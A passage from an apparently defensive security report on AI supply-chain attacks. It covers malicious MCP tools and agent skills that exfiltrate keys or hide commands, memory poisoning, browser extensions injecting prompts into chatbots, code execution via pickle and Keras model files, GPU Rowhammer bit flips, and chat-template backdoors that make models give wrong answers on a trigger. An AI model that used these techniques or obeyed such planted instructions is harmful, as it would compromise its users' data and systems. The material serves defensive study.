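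The table gives the share of these altered tools that three scanners detected and the share that at least one of six scanners detected. The last row gives the false alarms on 1,147 unaltered repositories of real tools.

| Behaviour | Cisco MCP Scanner | Tencent A.I.G | Bandit | Any of six scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the tool's input to an attacker | 86% | 53% | 83% | 91% |
| Downloading a program | 80% | 55% | 94% | 95% |
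| Misusing credentials | 48% | 47% | 95% | 95% |
| Deleting files | 45% | 39% | 86% | 86% |
| Encrypting files | 6% | 27% | 69% | 99.5% |
| Delaying the agent | 5% | 37% | 94% | 94% |
| Taking over graphics processors | 0% | 18% | 70% | 79% |
| Inserting false records into a database | 0% | 23% | 97% | 97% |
| *Unaltered repositories flagged* | *0.6%* | *38%* | *63%* | *66%* |

The Cisco scanner detected most tools that send data out or download programs, with few false alarms, but it detected none of the tools that insert false records. Bandit, a general checker for insecure Python code, flagged nearly all of those, but it also flagged 63% of the unaltered repositories, so its alarms are weak evidence. Tencent's scanner flagged unaltered repositories more often than tools that insert false records. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, raised no false alarms but missed at least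 98% of the tools for every behaviour.

Two of the researchers read 200 of the unaltered tools that the scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of the flags were probably false positives. Some of the unaltered tools may still have been malicious from the start.

False records are hard to detect because many legitimate tools also write to databases. In the experiment, the malicious function added one row to a small synthetic table, and nothing in that code is suspicious by itself. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's behavior with its description. This would expose a weather tool that writes to the agent's memory, but not a note-taking tool that does the same.

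The false alarms would overwhelm most reviewers. If 12% of the tools in a registry were malicious and the rates in the table held, about five out of six alarms from the combined scanners would be false.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi describes its audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Koi judged 341 of them (12 per cent) malicious, and 335 of these appeared to belong to a single campaign. The Hacker News (2026) traces the problem to ClawHub's open policy, which let anyone upload a skill.

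The campaign mainly relied on deceiving people. The documentation for a skill, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, told the user to install another program first. On Windows, that program was malware that recorded keystrokes, and on Macs it was a password stealer that criminals rent by the month. The attackers used agent skills to lure victims, but the same trick would work with almost any other download.

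Three of the remaining six skills used a similar trick with a fake login program. The other three attacked through the agent. Two of these had working search functions for a prediction market but hid a command among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. When the agent ran a search, the command gave the attacker control of the machine. The third posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's configuration file, where agents often keep their keys.

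Other counts differ. Koi, which sells protection against malicious skills, had found 824 of them by 16 February 2026. The marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the share was below 8%. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counted at least 1,184 malicious skills. Bitdefender estimated, according to Unit 42, that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious code. The firms looked at different times and may have used different criteria. They counted skills, so the figures don't show how many people installed a malicious one.

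OpenClaw responded by letting users report suspicious skills, and Koi released a tool that checks skills against its list of known malicious ones. Both measures work only after someone has recognised a skill as malicious. Pinning would not have helped, since these skills were malicious from the first version. Scanners that look for malicious code can also miss skills that consist entirely of prose. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, showed that written instructions alone could lead agents to write and run harmful code, and the two scanners they tested flagged none of the initial versions.

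### Changing what the agent remembers

A malicious tool can have a lasting effect by editing text that the agent will read later. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions, and many look up company documents in a retrieval database. The input to the model in such a system is

x = (s, u, R(u, D)),

where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message, D is the store of notes and documents, and R(u, D) is the handful of entries that the software retrieves for this message. To choose them, the software typically converts every entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the message in the same way, and takes the entries whose numbers are closest.

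An attacker with write access replaces one entry, turning D into D′. As in the bank example, the model and its weights are unchanged, so tests that don't use the store would not detect the change. The model's answer changes only when R selects the altered entry. Suppose a shop's support agent looks up the limit for automatic refunds, which the attacker has changed from $50 to $5,000. The agent then approves a $3,000 refund while following its instructions correctly. A change to the system prompt s has a wider effect because the model reads it in every conversation.

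*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 34 distinct attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 of which take effect only when the agent later recalls the planted content. A test run right after the tampering can therefore miss it if the test questions don't retrieve the altered entry. If a malicious tool has planted a false memory, the memory remains after the user uninstalls the tool.

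OWASP recommends recording the source, writer and time of every memory change in a log that allows additions but no edits. Staff can then trace a false entry and restore an earlier state. OWASP concedes that malicious changes are hard to separate from legitimate ones at scale, so someone still has to notice the false entry. The log also does not record changes made outside the software that keeps it, such as when a tool with access to the agent's files edits the memory file directly. A hash of the file, stored where the tool cannot change it, would reveal such an edit.

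OWASP also advises operators to limit which agents and sessions may write to each part of the memory. Fewer programs can then plant an entry, but the agent itself must keep its write access, which an attacker may be able to exploit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA that uses only ordinary queries to make an agent store malicious records. It got them into memory in 98.2% of attempts.

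Researchers have paid little attention to repairing compromised agents. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued for all kinds of attacks on agents, 14 (3.1%) correct a compromised state and 2 (0.4%) support recovery after an incident. Researchers had tested 278 attack-safeguard pairs, and the protection was strong in 32 (11.5%). The percentages are approximate because the two people who sorted the safeguards initially agreed on the type in only 69% of the cases they could compare.

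### Browser extensions on chatbot pages

When somebody uses a chatbot in a browser, the prompt box and the answer are parts of a web page. An extension with access to the page can read both and type into the prompt box. The chatbot's server can't easily distinguish this from the user's typing.

LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated the attack in July 2025 and named it "man in the prompt". LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes two tests using extensions with no special permissions. In the first, the extension received a question from a remote server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab, submitted the question and sent the answer back. It then deleted the chat to keep it out of the user's history. In the second, an extension wrote queries into the Gemini side panel in Google Workspace, which can search the user's email and every document shared with the user.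 This worked even with the panel closed.

Both tests tampered with the model's input. The same access would let an extension rewrite an answer before the user reads it, which would violate output integrity, but LayerX did not demonstrate that.

The malicious extensions that researchers have since found in use mostly steal conversations:

- Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports that an extension with more than 6 million users collected prompts and answers from ten AI services.
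- OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two imitations of a legitimate AI sidebar that copied ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats. According to The Hacker News (2026), they asked for consent to collect "anonymous" analytics data, and one had a "Featured" badge in Google's store.
- In March 2026, DomainTools' *OpenAI Anti-Ads Malware* (2026) exposed a supposed ad blocker for ChatGPT that sent copies of users' conversations to a private Discord channel.
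- eSecurity Planet's *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam* covers a group of fake AI assistants, 15 of which inserted their own interface elements into Gmail. This case comes closest to tampering, because the extensions changed what users saw.

ClaudeBleed, a flaw made public in May 2026, let other browser extensions control Claude in Chrome, an Anthropic extension that can read pages and act in the user's accounts. LayerX found that any extension could send it instructions, even one without special permissions. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* explains that Anthropic's extension trusted commands based on the web page they came from, without checking which program had issued them. A rogue extension could therefore pose as Claude's own website. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026)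 warned in July that such an extension could have Claude read the user's email. LayerX says Anthropic's first fix was partial and left the flaw exploitable.

Companies often decide which extensions to allow by the permissions they request. This misses the extensions in LayerX's tests, which requested none and would have received a low risk score. Approving a specific version is also unreliable when a remote server controls the extension, as with the fake assistants in the Gmail case, because the behaviour can change while the approved code stays the same. LayerX recommends monitoring what extensions do on the page, which is a service it sells. A cheaper option, which applies least privilege, is for users to open chatbots in a separate browser profile with no extensions. That keeps other extensions away from the prompt box, but it can't protect people who choose to install an AI assistant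 that turns out to be malicious.

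## Malware in model files, packages and inference servers

An organisation that runs its own model doesn't need a relay, but malware can still enter through the model file it downloads, the software packages that load the file, and the inference server. An inference server is a program that keeps the model in memory and answers requests.

### How loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but in memory those numbers are stored in Python objects that also define how the layers connect. To share the model, its developer has to convert these objects into a file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-based formats, which describe the model, from code-based formats, which store code objects directly.

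Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is code-based. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs one after another to rebuild the saved objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three types. An import fetches a function or class from any library on the computer, an invocation calls it with arguments from the file, and an alteration changes an existing object.

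A normal model file uses these instructions to import the function that builds a grid of numbers and call it with the stored weights. A malicious file uses the same instructions to import a function that runs operating system commands and call it with a command the attacker chose. Python makes either call while loading the file, so the attacker's command runs before the user has given the model any input. The rest of the file can still contain a working model.

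A safetensors file avoids the problem because it contains no instructions, only a header that lists the name, type and shape of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a weights-only setting that still reads pickle files but accepts only numbers and basic data types. In both cases the user needs separate code that defines the model's layers. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this moves the risk to that code, which can also be malicious if it comes from an unknown source.

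Pickle remains common in popular model repositories. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these models was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. These files are not malicious, but they keep users accustomed to loading a format that can run code.

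### Keras and its safe mode

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers use any Python function as a layer, called a Lambda layer. When a developer saves the model, Keras stores the function's compiled code in the file. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it.

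Keras 2.13 introduced a safe mode, on by default, that blocks Lambda code when loading files in the newer .keras format. Keras still loaded older formats, which safe mode didn't check. An attacker could avoid the protection by saving a malicious model in an older format, a technique called a downgrade attack. Oligo Security, a software security company, put harmless test code in an old-format file. The code ran when the researchers loaded the file with the newest version of Keras at the time, and when they gave it to Google's tool for converting models to run on phones.

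Digregorio and colleagues later found that Keras ignored the setting for these files even when the user had explicitly turned safe mode on, and that it gave no warning. The Keras developers closed this gap in version 3.11.3. Researchers have found several other ways around safe mode, including two that OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describe:

| Year | What safe mode failed to stop | When the attacker's code runs |
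|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A file that names an ordinary Python function as a layer | On loading |
| 2025 | A Lambda layer that calls Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | On loading |
| 2025 | Lambda code in an old-format file | On loading |
| 2026 | A layer that loads a second, outside model | When the model computes an output |
| 2026 | Lambda code, if the program rebuilds or copies layers without setting safe mode explicitly | On rebuilding or copying |

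Versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0, released in 2026, fix the last flaw. The first flaw existed even though the .keras format stores the model's structure as JSON, which is plain text and contains no instructions. The text could name a function, which Keras would then look up and call. Digregorio and colleagues found three similar flaws in Skops, a library that also uses JSON and advertises secure model storage. A data-based format protects users only if the loading program can't turn the data into function calls.

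When Digregorio and colleagues reported the old-format flaw, Google's security team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. Given the flaws found since, users would be wise to adopt Google's view and load unfamiliar Keras models only on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

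Published counts of malicious models vary widely. Smith and Ingram cite reports of more than 100 on Hugging Face in early 2024. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 in three months of monitoring. They also cite a scan by the company Protect AI that had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025.

The last figure is not a count of malware. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were image recognition models whose files call a general-purpose Python function to rebuild the model. Attackers use the same function, so a scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish these files from malicious ones.

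Early in 2025, ReversingLabs, another software security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had passed. Loading either model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands. The files were damaged after the malicious part. The scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the damage made it fail before it began looking. Python carries out instructions as it reads them, so it ran the attacker's code before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an attack on particular users.

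Machine learning libraries unpack several kinds of archive to reach the pickle inside, and scanners can also miss the pickle if they unpack the archive differently. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven such files, and no scanner could analyse any of them.

False alarms were a bigger problem in everyday use. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 697 harmless models (25.4%). Fickling flagged 99.6% of those it could read. ModelScan flagged only 4.2% but could not analyse about 30% of the files.

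The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file's instructions would do without carrying out the risky ones. It then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal steps in rebuilding a model. In three runs on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught every malicious model and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. With only 92 malicious examples, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. If one model in a thousand were malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for each real detection.

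The malware that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 was in a separate script, so no scanner of model files would have caught it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository's instructions were to run a loading script, which displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, this command led to the installation of a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and remote access keys.

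The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. Nobody has published a count of real victims. In April, another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script, five of them named after GGUF, a data-based format. Users who chose these models for their safer format would still have infected their computers by running the script.

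### Malware hidden in the weights

Researchers have also hidden malware in a model's weights. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes MaleficNet, a method that researchers from SRI and two European institutions first presented in 2022. It borrows a technique that lets many mobile phones share one frequency band. The method spreads each bit of the malware over many weights as a faint pattern and uses an error-correcting code to recover lost bits. The altered models performed almost as well as the originals, and the malware detectors that the researchers tried did not find the hidden program.

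A safetensors file can carry such a program, but loading the file doesn't run it, because the computer just multiplies and adds the weights as usual. A separate program has to know the pattern, extract the hidden bits, reassemble them and run the result. SRI raises the possibility that such malware could spread widely before something triggers it automatically, but that also requires the extraction program to be on the victim's computer. An attacker who can place a program there can already run malware, so MaleficNet mainly helps get a large payload past antivirus software.

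### Compromised packages

Model files depend on packages, which contain code by design. Python developers install most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), often through an automatic process that fetches the newest version.

In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions, needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer installed PyPI's copy instead. According to Smith and Ingram, the malicious package sent out usernames, internet addresses, system files, contents of the user's home directory, and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys.

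The March 2026 attack on users of LiteLLM, the relay software, used the genuine package. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities, on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated release process, and this exposed a token for publishing new versions. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the public source code was never altered, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

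Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, remote access keys and credentials for cloud services and databases, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found that it also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software.

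LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI operates the registry and dates the first report to 79 minutes after the upload. The versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times while they were available. Many of those downloads were probably automated builds, so the number of affected organisations is unknown.

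At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, users would have installed it roughly 260,000 times in the same period. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Users who had pinned an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs), which pins its dependencies.

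PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package, and a "cooldown", which tells the installer to ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, as well as two malicious versions of the telnyx package that were available for 3 hours 42 minutes on 27 March. Like pinning, a cooldown delays security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

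A cooldown also works only if someone else finds the malware before the cooldown ends. Trend Micro attributes the discovery of the LiteLLM attack to a bug that made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have gone undetected for longer than a three-day cooldown.

### Flaws in inference servers

An attacker may also reach a model through the server that runs it. In April 2025, the developers of vLLM, an open-source server for language models, disclosed a critical flaw in an optional feature called Mooncake, which lets several machines share the work of running a model. The machines exchanged data as pickles over a connection that accepted messages from any network address. Anyone who could reach the connection could send a pickle that ran a command, just as a malicious model file can. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw, which never affected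 servers that didn't use Mooncake.

The security company Wiz found a longer route into NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which NVIDIA fixed in August 2025 with release 25.07. It combined three flaws:

1. An attacker without an account sends a request that causes an error. The error message reveals the name of a memory area that part of the server uses internally.
2. Triton lets clients exchange large inputs and outputs through shared memory. The server didn't check whether the area a client named was its own, so the attacker could gain access to the internal one.
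3. By changing data in that area, the attacker could take control of the server process and run code.

From there the attacker could copy the model, read customers' requests and rewrite outputs. At the bank, the attacker could change the fraud score before it left the model server. If the server signed its scores with a key stored on the same machine, the malware could probably get a valid signature for the false score. Wiz listed altered responses among the attack's possible consequences.

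An attacker may not need a software flaw to tamper with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its interface requires no password. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, but some operators open it to the internet. A stranger can then replace a model with a version that has the same name but a different system prompt. Other users who request the model by name would receive answers shaped by the attacker's instructions.

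The disclosures for Triton and vLLM describe what an attacker could do, but actual attacks have been recorded against Ray, a program that distributes AI work across many machines. Ray's job interface ran any code submitted by anyone who could reach it. Researchers registered this as a vulnerability in 2023, but Ray's developers disputed that label because they intended Ray for closed networks. Many operators had still made it reachable from the internet.

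Attackers began exploiting exposed Ray clusters in September 2023, in a campaign researchers named ShadowRay. They mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' graphics processors and stole passwords and access tokens. A second campaign, reported in November 2025, turned exposed clusters into a network that mined cryptocurrency and searched for more victims. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Ray has since added an optional login token.

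### What attackers have used this access for

The attackers behind torchtriton, LiteLLM and the imitation Privacy Filter stole credentials, and those behind ShadowRay also mined cryptocurrency. The reverse shells in the two models from early 2025 could have served almost any purpose. No account of these incidents describes an attacker changing a model's output.

Fu and colleagues describe LiteLLM as the dominant open-source relay, with more than 240 million downloads of its Docker image. Attackers put malicious code in the file that handles prompts and answers for everyone who uses a company's gateway. From there they were well placed to rewrite tool calls, but they took credentials and cryptocurrency wallets instead.

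Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are shifting from conventional goals towards manipulating AI outputs. They show that access to an AI system makes this possible, but the malware incidents they cite involve theft or the ability to run code. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, also lists skewed results among the possible effects of a malicious model file but gives no recorded case. The clearest evidence of deliberate output tampering outside the laboratory is still the nine relays that inserted malicious code into tool calls.

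Money probably explains much of this pattern. A thief can sell or use a stolen cloud credential the same day, whereas a false output is valuable only to someone who knows which decision depends on it. Tampering may also be under-reported. Stolen credentials lead to unexpected bills and logins, and mining slows machines down, but a rewritten fraud score is much harder to notice.

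## Altering the model's weights and settings while it is in service

An attacker who gains access to a model server, or to the place where a company stores its models, can also change the model. A deployed model consists of weights, settings such as the system prompt and the decision threshold, and a computation graph, which lists the operations that turn an input into an output. The weights are held both in a stored file and in the memory of the machine that runs the model. An attacker can change either copy without changing the other, so each needs its own protection.

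### Editing the stored file

Companies often package a model with the software that runs it as a container image, and store the image in a registry from which servers download it. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Silent Sabotage*, describe a scan of the public internet for Trend Micro that found 8,817 supposedly private registries open to anyone. Of these, 6,259 (71%) also appeared to accept uploads, which would have let a stranger replace their images. The researchers inferred this from the servers' responses, without uploading anything. Another researcher was able to upload harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), which makes the 71% estimate plausible.

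The exposed images contained 1,453 different models. Some belonged to companies that sell traffic surveillance and face recognition to cities, and one set of files included the settings of a traffic inspection model. Almost half of the models were in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which stores the weights, the computation graph and a description of the inputs and outputs. The format has no built-in signature, so anyone who can write to the file can edit any of these parts.

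In a mock-up of the attack, Oliveira and Fiser downloaded an image, extracted its ONNX model, changed some parameters, repackaged the image and uploaded it again. Any server that fetched the image afterwards would have run the altered model. They suggest that such a model might mistake red cars for fire engines, but they give no measurements of what their altered model did. The experiment shows that an attacker can replace a model through an open registry, but not how precisely the attacker can control its errors.

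An attacker who edits the graph can leave every weight as it was. In the bank example, the attacker could add one operation after the model's last layer:

y′ = y · (1 − t),

where t is 1 for payments to one merchant and 0 for all others. A fraudulent payment to that merchant now scores 0 instead of 0.93, and every other score stays the same. A hash of the weights alone would still match, so the hash has to cover the whole file.

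Oliveira and Fiser recommend signing models and requiring a login for every registry. A server that checks the signature before loading an image would reject the altered version, provided the company keeps the signing key elsewhere. Making storage read-only for everyone except the company's build system also helps, because a stranger then can't replace an image. Neither signing nor read-only storage protects the weights once the server has loaded them into memory.

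### Rewriting weights in memory

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows how malware can plant a trojan in a model while it is running. The attacker has administrator rights on the machine and a copy of the model. The attacker prepares a patch in advance, and the malware finds the weights in memory and overwrites some of them.

To compute a patch, the researchers took normal training examples and added copies that contained a trigger and carried the label the attacker wanted. They then calculated which weights would most help the model fit this mixed data if they changed. In each layer they selected a small number of these weights and retrained only those:

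θ′ = θ + m · Δ,

where θ stands for the original weights, Δ for the changes found by training, and m is 1 for each selected weight and 0 for the rest. The normal examples in the data keep the model's ordinary accuracy from falling much.

The patch has to be small because a large download could set off the victim's network monitoring. The largest of the four models the researchers tested, an image classifier, took up 184 megabytes. For a detector of malicious PDF files, the trigger was an author name of a particular length together with a particular number of images. The researchers called a patch effective if accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by no more than 5 percentage points and the model gave the answer the attacker wanted for more than 90% of inputs with the trigger. They report that a few small patches were enough to meet this standard.

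An attacker with administrator rights could rewrite the model's outputs directly, so the main advantage of patching the weights is concealment. The stored file stays unchanged, and the patch disappears when the server restarts. Investigators who find the patch may be unable to work out what it does, because nobody can reliably read a network's behaviour from its weights. Researchers have designed patches to get past STRIP, a detector that disturbs an input and checks whether the model's answers vary as much as they should.

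Making the weights read-only in memory should block the basic attack. But the server must first write them there, which gives the attacker a brief chance to alter them, and malware running inside the server process can turn the protection off.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer changes data in memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Read-only permissions don't prevent this, because the attacker only reads, and only from their own rows.

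*TBT* (2019) proposed flipping several bits in a computer's main memory to plant a trojan in a deployed model. Kiribuchi and colleagues list Rowhammer among eleven major attacks on AI systems, though they found no entry for it in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of such attacks.

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They could open rows about 393,000 times in total between two refreshes of the same row. The memory appeared to track up to 16 heavily used rows in each bank (a section of the chip) and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers got around this by opening as many as 24 rows in turn. They could still open each one about 393,000 / 24 ≈ 16,400 times, enough to flip the most sensitive cell they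 found, which took about 12,300.

That narrow margin probably explains why they found only eight flips after hammering each of four banks for 30 hours. The same method produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction F. For ordinary values, the number is

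w = ± 2^(E − 15) · (1 + F/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field is 01110, or 14, and the fraction is 0, so w = 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 2^16 = 65,536. Flipping a fraction bit changes the weight much less. For example, flipping the seventh-lowest bit of the fraction turns 0.5 into 0.53125.

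Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.05, half of them negative. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically between −2 and 2. If one weight becomes 32,768, its term is more than 10,000 times as large as the rest of the sum. The neuron's output then dominates the sums of the neurons that receive it in the next layer, so the final answer hardly depends on the rest of the image. If the input to the damaged weight is 2 or more, the product exceeds 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and the computer may store it as infinity.

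Some bit flips do little harm. A damaged weight has no effect when its input is 0, and many networks replace negative sums with 0, so a large negative weight may only set one neuron's output to 0.

Lin and colleagues tested four of their flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy before | After flip D1 | After flip D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
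| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The test images fall into 1,000 categories, so the damaged models did about as well as random guessing. The other two flips changed fraction bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which placed a different model weight over the vulnerable memory bit. With D1, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. But the set-up favoured the attacker, because attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, error correction was off, and the victim's software immediately reused memory the attacker had released. For models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips landed on the top exponent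 bit.

A model that gets almost everything wrong is also easy to notice, so this attack suits sabotage better than a hidden change such as approving one merchant's payments. To make a hidden change, the attacker would probably need to flip several specific bits.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. On these workstation GPUs, it can correct one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC would have corrected all eight of the flips that Lin and colleagues produced. In their tests on the A6000, it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, and it takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

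Later attacks produced far more flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare them:

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

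The earlier attacks read all their rows about equally often, including decoy rows that only distract the chip's built-in defence. GPUThor reads the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys. With ECC off, it flipped about 189,000 bits in the 16 banks tested, including two bits in each of 387 blocks and three bits in each of two other blocks. ECC would therefore have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but the rest are enough for an attack.

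With ECC on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it, which can take about 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. For roughly 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, programs can still use the corrupted data. After about four days of preparation, the researchers used such errors to gain administrator rights on the host computer. An attacker with those rights could patch weights directly, as in the 2020 work, instead of waiting for a bit flip to change a useful one.

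GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs the researchers tried, or on those with HBM, the type of memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100. Operators of affected GPUs can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They can also give each customer a whole GPU or a separate partition, so that customers don't share a memory bank. This protects customers from one another, but it doesn't stop a malicious program on a GPU that only one customer uses.

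### Hashing the weights while the model runs

ECC checks small blocks of memory for faults, while software can check the weights as a whole by hashing them when the server starts and again at intervals. If the hashes differ, the server reloads the weights from a clean file. The check catches any change still present when it runs, including a triple flip that ECC has miscorrected. OWASP recommends checksums for stored model parameters, and researchers have proposed similar checks against bit flips.

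The weights remain unprotected between checks. If the bank's server handles 100 payments a second and hashes its weights once a minute, a change could affect up to 6,000 decisions before the next check. More frequent checks shorten this period but require more computing, since each has to read all the weights, which take up 14 gigabytes in a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

Malware with administrator rights can get around a check that compares the hash of the model's weights with a reference hash. It can replace the reference hash, alter the program that compares the hashes, or restore the original weights just before each check. Keeping the reference hash on another machine prevents only its replacement. Attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of the software it is running, can help reveal an altered checking program.

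The check should also cover the graph and the settings, since an attacker can raise the bank's threshold without changing any weights. OWASP also advises operators to protect the place where they store the system prompt.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat template is a small program that converts a conversation, before the model processes it, into the format the model learned in training. For example, it marks where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, stores the template in the model file.

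Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, warned that an attacker could download a model, edit its template and publish the altered file. The template T turns a conversation m into text for the model. The attacker replaces it with

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise,

where π is a hidden instruction and the plus sign means placing it in front. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before. With it, the model reads the attacker's instruction as if it came from the system's operator. Filters on the user's message can't catch the instruction, because the template adds it afterwards.

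In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such backdoors on 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

| Measure | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions, 18 models | about 90% | 15% |
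| Answers containing the attacker's web link | 0% | 90% |
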